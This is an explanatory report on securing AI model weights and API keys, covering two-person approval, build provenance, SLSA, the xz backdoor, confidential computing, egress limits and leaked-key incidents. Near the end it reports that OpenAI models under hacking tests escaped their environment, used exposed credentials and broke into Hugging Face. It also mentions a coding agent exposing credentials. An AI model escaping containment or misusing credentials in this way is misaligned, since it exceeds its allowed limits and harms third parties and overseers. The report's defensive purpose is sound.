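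Two people who work separately can still make the same mistake. ISMP Canada, a medication-safety organisation, distinguishes errors that arise in one person's mind from errors that arise from the task, such as misreading a badly printed decimal point. Double checks work best on the first kind, because two people's lapses are independent. A misleading label is likely to fool both of them. If an approval screen shows a file's name but not where the copy will go, every approver will miss the same theft. If one in ten bad requests looks harmless on the screen, approvers who rely on that screen will catch at most 90% of bad requests, however many approvers there are.

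A second person can also make the first less careful, since each may rely on the other to notice a problem. In the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, some partners told nurses who voiced a concern that everything was fine, and some rushed them. A researcher may likewise take less care over a request because someone else will check it, and the approver may assume that the researcher asked only for what she needed.

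### Two administrators who make the same change

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for the Soviet Union, was an administrator for some of the FBI's counterintelligence computers and could find out whether he was under investigation. Potter, Bellovin and Nieh cite his case in *Two-Person Control Administration* to show how much damage a rogue administrator can do. Such a person can even replace the software that detects intruders. They propose ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"), a system in which a second administrator repeats the work instead of approving it.

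1. ISE-T gives each administrator a separate copy of the machine's files.
2. Each carries out the task in their own copy, and neither can alter the real machine.
3. The system compares the files that each has changed, leaving out irrelevant ones such as personal command histories.
4. If the changes match, ISE-T applies them to the real machine. If they don't, it shows both administrators the differences.

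Potter and colleagues asked nine experienced computer users to do 11 tasks, each working alone, and compared the results. The researchers rated the results as equivalent for eight of the ten ordinary tasks, including installing a program and changing the time of a scheduled job. That rating was slightly generous, because one user set up a daily job in a different file from the others.

The other two ordinary tasks produced false alarms because their results varied. Installing a remote-login service creates a new random key each time. When users edited a settings file to turn on a network service, some turned it on for one protocol and some for two, and some added a comment.

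For the last task, each user had to create a back door, a hidden way to regain full control of the machine. No two users did it in the same way, so the comparison flagged every one. That is encouraging, but the test was easy because an honest partner wouldn't create a back door, so a lone attacker's would always show up as a difference. Two administrators who had agreed on the same back door would get it past the comparison.

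False alarms also give an attacker an opportunity. When the results differ, the two administrators have to discuss which is right, and a confident attacker may persuade a less experienced colleague to copy the attacker's version. The colleague is then following instructions, and the check is no more independent than a primed hospital check.

Potter and colleagues didn't measure how much time ISE-T adds, but doing every task twice must roughly double the labour. They admit that ISE-T is too expensive for many commercial sites. They also describe a cheaper version in which one administrator works alone. The system records every change, with the number of the ticket that explains it, for an auditor to review later. The changes take effect at once, so a back door could stay open until the audit.

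An AI developer could use the full ISE-T method for a few critical changes, such as new rules about who may export weights. Two engineers would each write the rule from the same ticket, and the system would apply it only if both versions had the same effect. ISE-T would not protect the weights from someone who only reads or copies them, because neither action changes the machine and there would be nothing to compare.

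### How shared weaknesses change the odds

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over any one account in a year, and needs two accounts to steal the weights, one to request access and one to approve it. The chance of getting both is the chance of taking over the first multiplied by the chance of taking over the second after taking over the first.

If each account has a 1% chance of being compromised and the two are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. Requiring the second account therefore makes the theft 100 times less likely. But suppose the same phishing message or software flaw can reach both people, so that the second account is compromised 30% of the time once the first has been. The chance of losing both is then 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 0.3%. This is about a third of the risk with a single account, but 30 times the risk if the accounts were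 independent.

Requiring a third account with the same weakness helps less than making the first two independent. If the third is also compromised 30% of the time when the others are, the chance of losing all three is 0.09%, nine times the chance of losing two independent accounts.

The 30% figure is illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured the actual rate at an AI company. But one break-in can expose several people, as Hacktron's did at OpenAI.

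Collusion is more likely when a dishonest requester can seek out a willing approver. Suppose any one of ten approvers can approve a request, and each has a 1% chance of being willing to join a theft. If the requester can find out who is willing and choose that person, the chance of getting help is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If the system picks the approver at random, the chance is 1%.

Choosing an approver at random works only if the requester can't keep trying. If one of the ten approvers is an accomplice, a requester who can withdraw and resubmit a request has a better than even chance of drawing the accomplice within seven attempts. The system should therefore keep the same approver when someone resubmits a request, or count the withdrawals and alert security.

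### Keeping the second person independent

According to Pedersen, casinos choose the people who count their money from unrelated parts of the organisation, and often include a member of the state's gaming commission. Such people don't share a manager, and they have fewer chances to become friends or trade favours. For something as rare as exporting a leading model, an AI developer could give one of the approval votes to somebody outside the company. Pedersen also cites international guidance on nuclear weapons work, which recommends changing who is paired with whom so that the pairs don't grow complacent.

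Separating the teams does little against a hacker if every team uses the centrally managed laptops that Barrett and colleagues warn about. The 30% in the example might then be closer to 100%. Approvers therefore need devices and logins that the requester's administrators can't control.

The second person also has to understand the action they are checking. The US Air Force requires each person in a two-person team working on nuclear weapons to be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised act quickly. Specific instructions can help. When researchers changed a hospital checklist to explicitly tell nurses to check the patient's identification, the share of identification errors the nurses detected rose by 65 percentage points. An approval form could likewise ask whether the destination matches the servers named in the ticket, which is easier to answer reliably than whether the request seems appropriate.

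Approvers need this context but should not have access to the weights, because access would make each of them another target for attackers. Airlines faced a similar problem after a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit in 2015 and crashed the plane. Canada and the United States required two people in the cockpit at all times. When the European regulator surveyed the industry, many pilots said the rule created more risks than it removed. Pilots' representatives had pointed out that it could bring crew members into the cockpit who had not passed the same background checks.

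Heavy workloads lead people to skip checks or do them badly. Zhao and colleagues list interruptions, time pressure and the lack of an available colleague among the reasons nurses don't follow double-checking rules, and recommend keeping mandatory double-checks for higher-risk situations. A cancer centre in Singapore dropped them altogether after staff worried that double-checking had become a "ritualistic chant". Reported errors fell from between six and eight a year to four. Because staff may not report every error, this is weak evidence that the centre became safer, but it gives no sign that safety got much worse. An AI developer shouldn't drop approval for weight exports on this evidence, but could reasonably drop it for actions that can't expose the weights.

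Approvers must also feel free to refuse. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. Engineers may similarly hesitate to refuse a manager's request. Letting approvers refuse without giving the requester a reason may help.

A developer can test whether its approvers are paying attention by sending them deliberately bad requests, such as one that names the wrong checkpoint or an unknown destination, and counting how many they reject. The approvers shouldn't know which requests are tests, and the system must block any that they approve by mistake. A short run of good results is weak evidence, because approvers who miss one bad request in ten would still have about a 4% chance of rejecting the first 30. They would have to reject about 300 test requests in a row to show with similar confidence that they miss fewer than one in 100.

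## Letting reviewed software, not people, read the weights

Inference servers use the weights every time they answer a customer. A service that handles a hundred requests a second handles more than eight million a day, so no team could approve each use. A developer can instead let only a small set of programs, and no people, read the weights, and require independent review of every change to those programs. The programs change far less often than customers use them, so a second engineer has time to read each change.

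A program that can read the weights can also send them elsewhere, and one malicious line may be enough to make it do so. The developer therefore needs evidence that the server is running the program that engineers reviewed, and a limit on what can leave the server in case they missed something.

### From a proposed change to a running program

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a chain of checks that the company uses to protect customers' data. Borg is the system that starts and runs programs across Google's data centres. Applied to model weights, the chain would work like this:

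1. An engineer proposes a change to the inference program. At least one other engineer must review it, and the program's owners must approve it.
2. A build system turns the approved source code into a program that a machine can run. It works in a locked-down environment that the engineers can't enter. It also issues provenance, a signed certificate that lists the source code, the outside components, the build settings and a hash of the finished program.
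3. When someone asks Borg to start the program, Borg checks it against a policy for that service. A program that passes gets a cryptographic credential. A program that fails doesn't start, even if the person asking has permission to start programs.
4. The program presents its credential to the key management system, which unwraps the data key for that program and for nobody's personal account.

An attacker who skips the review has no approved source code to build from. If the attacker alters the program after the build, its hash no longer matches the certificate. An attacker who runs a different program on the same machine has no credential to show the key management system.

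Google applies the same review to a program's settings. This matters for weights because a backup program might read its destination address from a settings file, and someone could steal the model by changing that address without touching the code. The policy for each service is also code, so nobody can loosen it alone.

In an emergency, an engineer can bypass the chain and start an unreviewed program by setting an override and giving a reason. Google then records a snapshot of the code and alerts its security team and the service's owners. A separate check runs at least once a day and notifies the owners of any program that started this way or no longer meets its policy. An unreviewed program could copy model weights before anyone responded to an alert, so an AI developer should deny such programs access to the weights, even in an emergency.

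Google also makes an exception to human review before deployment for the iterative development of machine-learning code, which is much of an AI developer's work. It says such review doesn't suit this work and that it uses other controls instead, which it doesn't describe. A researcher may rewrite an experiment twenty times in an afternoon, too often for a colleague to read each version.

### What the SLSA levels require

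Google has put key ideas from its system into Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an open specification that any company can use. SLSA's *Build* and *Source* describe its two separate tracks, which grade how a company builds its software and how it manages the source code.

| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists but is easy to forge | The company keeps its code in a version control system |
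| 2 | A hosted build platform signs the provenance | The system keeps a permanent history of who changed what |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from them | The system enforces the company's own rules for changes |
| 4 | (no such level) | Two trusted people must agree to every change |

Build level 3 keeps the signing key away from the build because a build runs commands that engineers write. If those commands could read the key, an engineer could use it to sign a false certificate for any program.

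RAND asks for SLSA level 3 for all software at SL4. It warned in 2024 that the specification did not protect against tampering with the source code, or against a supplier who writes malicious code on purpose. SLSA (2025) added a source track in version 1.2 that November. A company that claims "level 3" should therefore say which track it means, because even a perfect build system will build and sign a back door if one engineer can put it in the source code.

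At SLSA source level 4, the author of a change counts as one of the two people if the company trusts that author to approve changes. SLSA requires review of the final version, so an author can't get approval for a harmless draft and then add a line. An author also needs a new review to move approved code to another project, where it might do something different.

A company may exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates outside components, from two-person review only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An AI coding agent that takes instructions from one engineer shouldn't qualify, because that engineer could tell it to submit a change that nobody else had read.

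### How the xz back door got through

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins to one of his Linux machines were using too much computing power. He traced the problem to xz, a free compression library, and found that someone had hidden a back door in it. Freund timed a failed login at about 0.8 seconds with the altered library and 0.3 seconds without it (*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, 2024).

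The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, had worked on xz for more than two years as a diligent contributor, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Meanwhile, other accounts complained that the project's founder, Lasse Collin, was too slow to approve changes. O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* describes these complaints as coordinated and says they eventually convinced Collin to make Tan a maintainer. Tan could then add code without anyone's approval, as The Intercept (2024) reported, so the attack did not have to get past a two-person rule.

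A second reviewer might have missed the back door anyway. Most of the malicious code was in compressed files that looked like test data, which a reviewer can't read by comparing lines of text. A single-character typo disabled one of the project's tests. The attacker put the lines that activated the back door only in the packaged release, not in the public source code, as Cox explains in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*. Digital signatures didn't expose the attack either, because Tan had taken control of the project and signed the packages.

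A build made directly from the public source code would have left out the activating lines. Tan could have responded by adding them to the source code, but other people could then have seen them. That is a good argument for build systems that accept only reviewed source code, though reviewers might not have understood what the lines did.

The back door targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use xz, but Debian and several other versions of Linux had modified it to load a library that loads xz. If such a back door reached an inference server, an attacker might read the weights from memory without changing the inference program. The review therefore has to cover all software on the server that can access its memory.

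Even a fairly small program can contain a lot of software to review. Cox counts 1,581 packages from 137 modules in kubelet, which manages other programs on a server. Google says it often can't apply its own review controls to every change that outside developers make to the free software it uses. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict security review because they depend on so many other components, and that securing or replacing them would take a very large effort. Removing components is often easier than reviewing them. Cox notes that Linux developers were discussing whether to remove the link to xz for security reasons weeks before the attack.

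A developer can also check the build system by having two separate systems build the same source code and comparing the results. To go undetected, an attacker would have to alter both in the same way. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces exactly the same program. Many builds aren't reproducible because they include the time, the machine's name or the name of a temporary folder. According to Cox, the Go programming language now builds reproducibly on any operating system or processor. Comparing builds doesn't reveal a back door in the source code, because both systems would reproduce it. SLSA has also drafted a track for verifying the machines on which builds run.

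### Doing research on a model without being able to copy it

A public service only has to accept text and return text, so a small reviewed program can handle it, but researchers need more access than that. At SL3 and above, RAND expects every copy of the weights to sit behind an interface that makes copying difficult, and it describes three designs for such an interface.

One design gives researchers only a few fixed functions, which the security team has certified as hard to abuse. For fine-tuning, one function could take the numbers that represent a piece of text and return the output of the model's final layer. The researcher compares this with the desired output and sends back gradients, which are numbers showing how the output should change. A second function works backwards through the model and returns the gradients for the input. With these two functions, a researcher can train a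 small component that produces the model's input, while the model's weights stay on the server.

Certifying a function requires checking whether its outputs could reveal the weights, not only whether it copies them. A function that returns one weight at a time may look harmless, but a thief could copy the whole model by calling it a trillion times. RAND gives another example, a function that lets researchers choose their own formula for scoring the model. An engineer could write formulas whose scores reveal the weights.

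Even the outputs of a public interface can reveal more about a model's weights than its designers intended. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models through the company's API for less than $20, though one layer is only a small part of a model.

Another design lets researchers run any code they like on the server but limits how much data comes out. RAND's example has one connection that only accepts code and data, and another that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 890 bits a second. (RAND says about 100 bits, which looks like a slip for bytes.)

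This is enough to answer many questions about how a model works, if the researcher does the analysis on the server. If a model's layers are 16,000 numbers wide and each number takes two bytes, the activity of one layer for a single token fills 32 kilobytes, so the researcher could take out about twelve such records an hour. That is far too few for studying millions of tokens elsewhere, but a program on the server could study all of them and return a graph. Researchers who like to browse through raw numbers looking for unexpected patterns would find this design frustrating.

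RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 accounts, and offers 1% of the weights a year as an example of a ceiling on total output. For a 2-terabyte model, that ceiling would be 20 gigabytes a year, which two researchers would exceed by using their full quotas. All 50 could take out 600 gigabytes a year. A developer would have to cut the quotas or accept a much higher ceiling.

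The most flexible design is an isolated room where engineers can do anything with the weights on computers with no outside connection. No phone or storage device may enter or leave. This suits work that needs raw access, such as writing a new program to compress the weights, or using existing debugging and interpretability software that loads the whole model. The design relies on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper. RAND considers it promising but costly and hard to expand, and warns that it may become harder to make sure nobody is carrying a digital device.

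Some jobs, such as setting up a new data centre, require a full copy of the weights. No interface can serve these jobs, so each one still needs approval from several people.

At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software to enforce the interface and requires every connection to the outside to pass through specialised hardware. This hardware can't run arbitrary code, so an attacker who has taken over the server can't reprogram it. It accepts only simple requests, mainly for inference and, where necessary, for training. This seems to rule out letting researchers upload their own code from outside, so more research would have to move into isolated rooms.

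### Confidential computing and attestation

A restricted interface controls what researchers can do but doesn't stop an administrator from reading the decrypted weights in the server's memory. Confidential computing addresses this by running the inference program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read.

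The key management system also needs to know that the protected area exists and what is running in it. It finds out through attestation, in which the processor issues a signed report about the software it has loaded. A typical exchange goes as follows:

1. The server loads the inference program into the protected area. As it does so, the processor calculates a hash of the program. The program creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and the private key never leaves the protected area.
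2. The key management system sends a random number that it has never used before.
3. The processor signs a report containing the program's hash, the random number and the program's new public key. It signs with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
4. The key management system checks the signature. It checks the random number too, because an attacker might otherwise send an old report from an honest machine. Then it compares the hash with its list of approved builds.
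5. If everything matches, the key management system encrypts the data key with the program's public key and sends it. Only the program in the protected area can decrypt the data key and use it to open the weights.

The hash on the approved list is the one in the build system's signed certificate, which links attestation to the earlier review. If someone changes one character of the reviewed program, the hash changes and the server gets no key. But attestation shows only which program is running. If two engineers approved a program with a flaw that leaks the weights, the key management system will still send it the key. Anyone who can add a hash to the approved list can get a malicious program accepted, so changes to the list need a second person's approval too.

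RAND sets three conditions for using confidential computing to protect weights. The protected area must resist physical attacks. It must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. The key that encrypts the weights must be created inside the protected area and stored nowhere else. This last condition is stricter than the exchange above, in which a key management system outside the server can also unwrap the data key. Meeting it would remove that system as a target, but a service with hundreds of servers would need a separately encrypted copy of the model for each one, or a safe way for protected areas to pass the key to one another.

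The chips that run large models gained these features only recently. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, was the company's first graphics processing unit (GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work) with a confidential computing mode. Nvidia says its next generation, Blackwell, also protects data on the links between GPUs, which matters because a 2-terabyte model must be split across many of them. In mid-2024, the experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, but RAND added that the GPU versions then available did not protect against physical attacks.

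In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed how much that gap matters with an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's main processor and its memory chips and recorded the encrypted traffic. The Intel and AMD processors they tested always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, so the researchers could find patterns and work out secret keys, in some cases including the key that signs attestation reports. Someone with that key can forge a report and obtain the data key for an unprotected machine. The researchers also showed that forged reports could make an AI program appear to have Nvidia's GPU protection when it had none.

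The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. A developer that runs its own guarded data centre can make that difficult, though a technician who works there might manage it. The risk is greater when the model runs on another company's premises, because the people who control the building are among those the technology is meant to keep out. Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks of this kind from the protections they promise.

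By late 2026, developers could buy confidential computing products. These were a useful barrier against remote hackers and administrators but did not meet all of RAND's conditions. For SL5, RAND recommends developing a new device, similar to a hardware security module but designed to run AI models, that would use the weights without ever releasing them.

### Limiting how much data can leave

An egress limit is meant to work even if all of these checks fail. It caps how much data can leave the protected servers in a given time, regardless of who sends it or why. This defence suits model weights unusually well because they are much larger than the text a model produces.

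Copying a 2-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits a second. The slower connection could still carry about 27 billion tokens of plain text a day, at four bytes per token.

A thief may not need all 2 terabytes. RAND notes that models still work decently when each weight takes only 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size. Many large models also split their weights into groups called "experts" and use only a few of these groups for each token. RAND says stealing part of such a model, perhaps 25%, might be enough to gain dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises developers to set their limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is.

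The table shows how long different copies would take. The last row assumes a model with 10 billion weights.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 10 megabits a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full model | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 18.5 days | 571 years |
| All the weights at 4 bits each | 500 GB | 7 minutes | 4.6 days | 143 years |
| A quarter of the weights at 4 bits each | 125 GB | 100 seconds | 28 hours | 36 years |
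| A small model at 4 bits per weight | 5 GB | 4 seconds | 67 minutes | 17 months |

At 10 megabits a second, the limit mainly gives somebody time to notice the theft. Eighteen days is probably long enough for a security team that watches its traffic, but a 28-hour theft could go unnoticed over a weekend. Anthropic has introduced preliminary limits of this kind and hopes eventually to lower them enough that a thief would struggle to finish before being detected. At 400 kilobytes an hour, the limit would protect a large model even if nobody noticed the theft for years.

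The experts RAND interviewed had a "heated debate" about egress limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they would hardly affect legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different limits and systems in mind. A server for a few researchers can work under a very low limit, but a public service needs a higher one to send answers to its users.

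RAND's example for SL4 would cap a protected site's total yearly output, across all its connections, at perhaps 5% of the size of the weights. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes, or about 25 billion tokens. A service that produced a billion tokens a day would reach the yearly limit in 25 days. The developer could raise the cap to fit, but a year of output at that rate comes to almost 1.5 terabytes, enough room for nearly three copies of the model at 4 bits per weight.

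A thief couldn't use all that capacity, because customers would complain if they received scrambled weights instead of answers. If the thief hid the weights in 1% of the output, stealing a 4-bit copy would take about 34 years. So although the sceptics are right that a busy service can't keep to RAND's 5% limit, a looser limit could still make theft very slow if a monitor also checks that the output looks like ordinary answers. RAND asks for this kind of automated monitoring at SL3, to flag sudden rises in traffic and large amounts of unreadable output.

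Legitimate traffic other than answers is harder to limit. Servers send out logs, performance measurements and sometimes crash reports, which can contain whatever was in memory at the time. A developer has to find all of these flows before it can set a low limit without breaking something. RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit at SL4, for example through cables that can't carry more, because an attacker who controls the server could switch off a software limit. Connections within the site can stay fast, as the GPUs require, as long as the links to the outside are slow.

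Egress limits will protect less if smaller models become dangerous. The 5-gigabyte model in the table could be copied out in about an hour at 10 megabits a second, and a limit low enough to prevent that would also prevent most useful work. RAND accepts that egress limits may then no longer be workable.

Network limits don't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so RAND's SL4 measures include removing or sealing USB ports and banning phones and laptops near the servers. RAND also recommends placing software inside the protected site that continually tries to copy itself to an internet address, to find routes nobody has thought of. A team should also try to get data out manually, starting from the server that holds the weights.

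## API keys in plaintext: how they leak and what replaces them

Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of a model because the model is so large, but they don't protect an API key, which is usually a few dozen characters long. RAND's example of a strict limit, 400 kilobytes an hour, would still let out about 8,000 keys of 50 characters in that time, and anyone who can see a key on a screen can photograph it. Developers try to keep keys out of files that many people can read, and to make a copied key of little use.

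### Why a copied key is so useful

A plaintext key is one stored or sent unencrypted. Anyone who reads it can use it, since most API keys are bearer credentials. Copying a key leaves the original in place, so nothing appears to be missing. The service that accepts the key usually logs each use, but it has no record of who read the file containing the key, so the owner may first learn of the theft from an unexpected bill.

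In SE Radio's 2026 podcast *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management*, McDaniel explains that an API key both identifies the caller and grants permission to act, so whoever holds it has standing access. He adds that API keys don't expire by default. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets.

Many keys also grant far more access than their programs need. A programmer who isn't sure which functions a program will call can avoid permission errors by giving its key access to everything, and few people narrow that access later.

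### Where keys leak

The best-known route is source code. A programmer writes a key into a program to get it working, which is called hardcoding, and then publishes the program. Deleting the key from the latest version doesn't solve the problem, because Git, the system most programmers use to manage code, keeps every saved version, and other people may have copied the code. TechRepublic's *AI Giants Accidentally Leaking Secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Wiz found AI companies' secrets in deleted repositories and in developers' own copies, which most scanners never check.

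Programmers often move keys into a separate settings file, commonly named .env, and tell Git to leave that file out. If they forget, they publish the keys along with the code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, has added more settings files that often contain keys. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP files on public GitHub, and GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Popular setup guides had recommended putting keys directly into these files.

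Websites leak keys because visitors can read the page code that their browsers download. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis of 10 million websites that found 1,748 credentials for 14 providers, including cloud and payment services. Of the exposures in JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, 62% appeared only in the bundles that developers' tools assemble for publication. A scan of the source code could miss these keys because the tools may insert them from a settings file at the last step.

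Keys also leak through ordinary work. A program that logs every request in full logs the key too. Researchers often use notebooks, which save code together with its output, so a printed key can stay in the file after someone deletes the line that printed it. Colleagues paste keys into chat messages and repair tickets when something breaks and somebody needs access quickly. GitGuardian says about 28% of the incidents it records start entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, and that these are more likely to be critical.

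AI coding tools give people another place to paste keys. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of conversations in which people asked AI models for code, used software to flag chats that might contain secrets. A manual check of 209 flagged chats found real secrets in 111. Users had supplied the secrets in 84 of those chats, and these 84 contained 34 different keys, some still in use.

A coding agent can also find keys by itself. SE Radio podcast host Priyanka Raghavan described how Claude exposed credentials from her .env file even though she had told Git to ignore the file. That setting only stops Git from saving the file, so other programs on the same computer can still read it.

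Agents can also leak keys through skills, which are packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a task. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes keys exposed in a skill's written instructions and in printed output that becomes part of the model's input. Scanners that look for secrets in program code don't cover these channels.

A thief who gets into a developer's machine can collect many keys at once. GitGuardian studied data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack in late 2025 that spread through software packages and stole credentials. It found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines, and each secret appeared about nine times on average. Most of the machines were automated servers that build and test software, so securing employees' laptops would have protected fewer than half of them.

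### How many keys leak

GitGuardian has scanned every new commit (saved change) on public GitHub since 2018. McDaniel says it uses more than 600 detectors for different kinds of secret and checks whether the surrounding code uses the detected text to gain access. It found 28.65 million new secrets this way in 2025, 34% more than the year before.

The number of commits grew faster, by 43% to about 1.94 billion, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The rise in leaks therefore seems to come from people writing more code, not from programmers becoming more careless.

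The result also depends on the detectors. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) quotes GitGuardian's original count of 23.8 million secrets for 2024. GitGuardian later applied its newest method to the same year and got about 21 million. Comparing the two published totals would give growth of 21%, not 34%.

GitGuardian found 1,275,105 secrets for AI services in 2025, up 81%, including 113,000 keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. AI services still accounted for only about 4.5% of all the secrets it found that year, and about 8% of the increase in the total.

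GitGuardian also found that commits naming Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, against 1.5% for all public commits. McDaniel says the rate climbed to almost four times the baseline in August, then fell after Anthropic updated the model. He thinks it is unclear whether the tool itself causes more leaks, and suspects that people who let it commit code also spend less time checking that code. The projects may also differ, since someone building a new app around several online services has more keys to leak than someone fixing an old program.

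GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The internal repositories presumably belong to organisations that use its products, which may not be typical, but people plausibly take less care with code they expect only colleagues to see. An AI developer should worry more about secrets in internal repositories than about the public total, because an attacker who takes over one employee's account can search every repository that employee can read.

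GitGuardian profits when companies worry about leaked keys, so its figures need independent support. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* treats them as a vendor's measurement but cites academic work by Meli and colleagues, who also found large numbers of secrets on GitHub, many of which still worked long after they were published there. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) describes a six-month study of more than 100,000 repositories in which new secrets kept appearing. In a survey cited in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, 30.3% of developers had come across a leak.

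This research supports the claim that leaks are common, but not the exact figure of 28.65 million. The hand check in *WildCode Revisited* shows that automated counts include false alarms, and GitGuardian can't test whether many kinds of secret work.

AI companies also leak keys. According to SecurityWeek, Wiz found that 65% of the Forbes AI 50 companies with a presence on GitHub had leaked secrets. Wiz sells security products, so it has an interest in reporting leaks, but it notified the companies, and a company can easily check whether a key is its own.

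### What three sets of leaked keys opened

On 13 July 2025, an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency published a script on GitHub that contained a private API key for xAI. The key gave access to at least 52 of the company's models, including one created four days earlier, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). The repository disappeared soon after a researcher emailed the employee, but the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity reported the leak on 14 July.

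An xAI employee had made the same mistake earlier that year. GitGuardian emailed the employee on 2 March, but the key was still valid on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported in May that the key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. Some were unreleased, and some appeared to have been trained further on data from SpaceX and Tesla. For almost two months, only the employee had been warned, so companies should make sure such alerts also reach their security staff.

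On 13 November 2025, a contractor for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises other organisations on computer security, created a public GitHub repository named "Private-CISA", apparently to move files between a work laptop and a home computer. It came to hold administrator keys for three accounts on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government work, and a spreadsheet of plaintext passwords for dozens of internal systems. It also contained certificates for about a dozen security courses the contractor had passed. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that he had switched off the GitHub feature that blocks users from publishing secrets.

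The repository went offline in mid-May 2026, about three weeks after some of the most sensitive secrets appeared in it. The AWS keys worked for another 48 hours. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a researcher found on 20 May that a private key with full access to all the code in one of CISA's GitHub organisations was still valid, and the agency was still replacing other credentials a week after the first warning. Someone with that private key could have taken over the systems that build CISA's software and changed the rules that protect its code. Such rules can include two-person review, which gives little protection if one stolen key can turn it off.

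CISA said it had no indication that anyone had compromised sensitive data. But GitHub publishes a live feed of public changes, and the researcher, Dylan Ayrey, said he had evidence that attackers watch that feed for keys. Someone who had copied the keys but not yet used them would have left little evidence for CISA to find.

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models and datasets, shows how leaked keys can help in an attack on someone other than their owner. OpenAI was testing its models for hacking ability when they escaped their test environment and broke into the site. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found and used publicly exposed credentials for four accounts on four services along the way. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. The owners may have thought these accounts held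 nothing worth stealing. OpenAI did not state in its July update when the credentials became public.

Inside Hugging Face, the models took further credentials for the company's cloud and server clusters, then moved between several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and advised users to replace their own access tokens. The stolen credentials were therefore useful for only a few days, but the models could do a lot in that time. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports about 17,600 actions in roughly two and a half days, or nearly five a minute.

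### What a thief can do with different keys

A customer's key for calling a model mainly lets a thief run up bills, and the loss stops once the provider revokes the key.

A key that gives access to stored conversations, uploaded files or a database may also expose customer data. A leak then harms people who couldn't have protected the key.

The xAI keys gave access to unreleased models. A thief could have studied the models' abilities, used them without any safeguards xAI planned to add before release, or tried to extract private information from those fine-tuned on SpaceX data. KrebsOnSecurity's reports describe access for sending requests to the models, and a public model API has no request that downloads the weights.

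An internal key can expose model weights if it gives access to the place where a company stores them. Wiz found that one AI company had leaked a Hugging Face token with access to about 1,000 private models. Hugging Face stores models as files, so a token that can read a private model can normally download its weights. Keys for build systems, cloud administration or the key management system can also give indirect access to weights. A developer should therefore protect all these keys as carefully as the weights, even though they look the same as keys for less sensitive services.

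### Storing keys safely and limiting what they open

A secret store, also called a vault, keeps keys encrypted and releases them only to programs with permission. A program fetches a key when it needs one and keeps it in memory for as short a time as possible. The source code then contains only the key's name, so publishing the code doesn't publish the key. The store also logs each fetch, and staff can replace a key in one place.

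But the program still receives the whole key, and a careless line of code can print it into a log. Large companies also tend to end up with several stores. McDaniel calls this "vault sprawl" and says it leaves staff unsure which store a key belongs in, or whether they have replaced every copy.

A company that issues keys to customers can avoid storing the keys at all:

1. It generates a long random key and shows it to the customer once.
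2. It calculates a hash of the key, saves the hash, and deletes the key.
3. When a request arrives, it hashes the key in the request and looks for a match.

Someone who steals the company's database gets only the hashes, which the service doesn't accept as keys. To recover a key from its hash, the thief would have to guess it, and a key of 32 random bytes has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The customer can't store only a hash, because the customer's program has to send the key itself.

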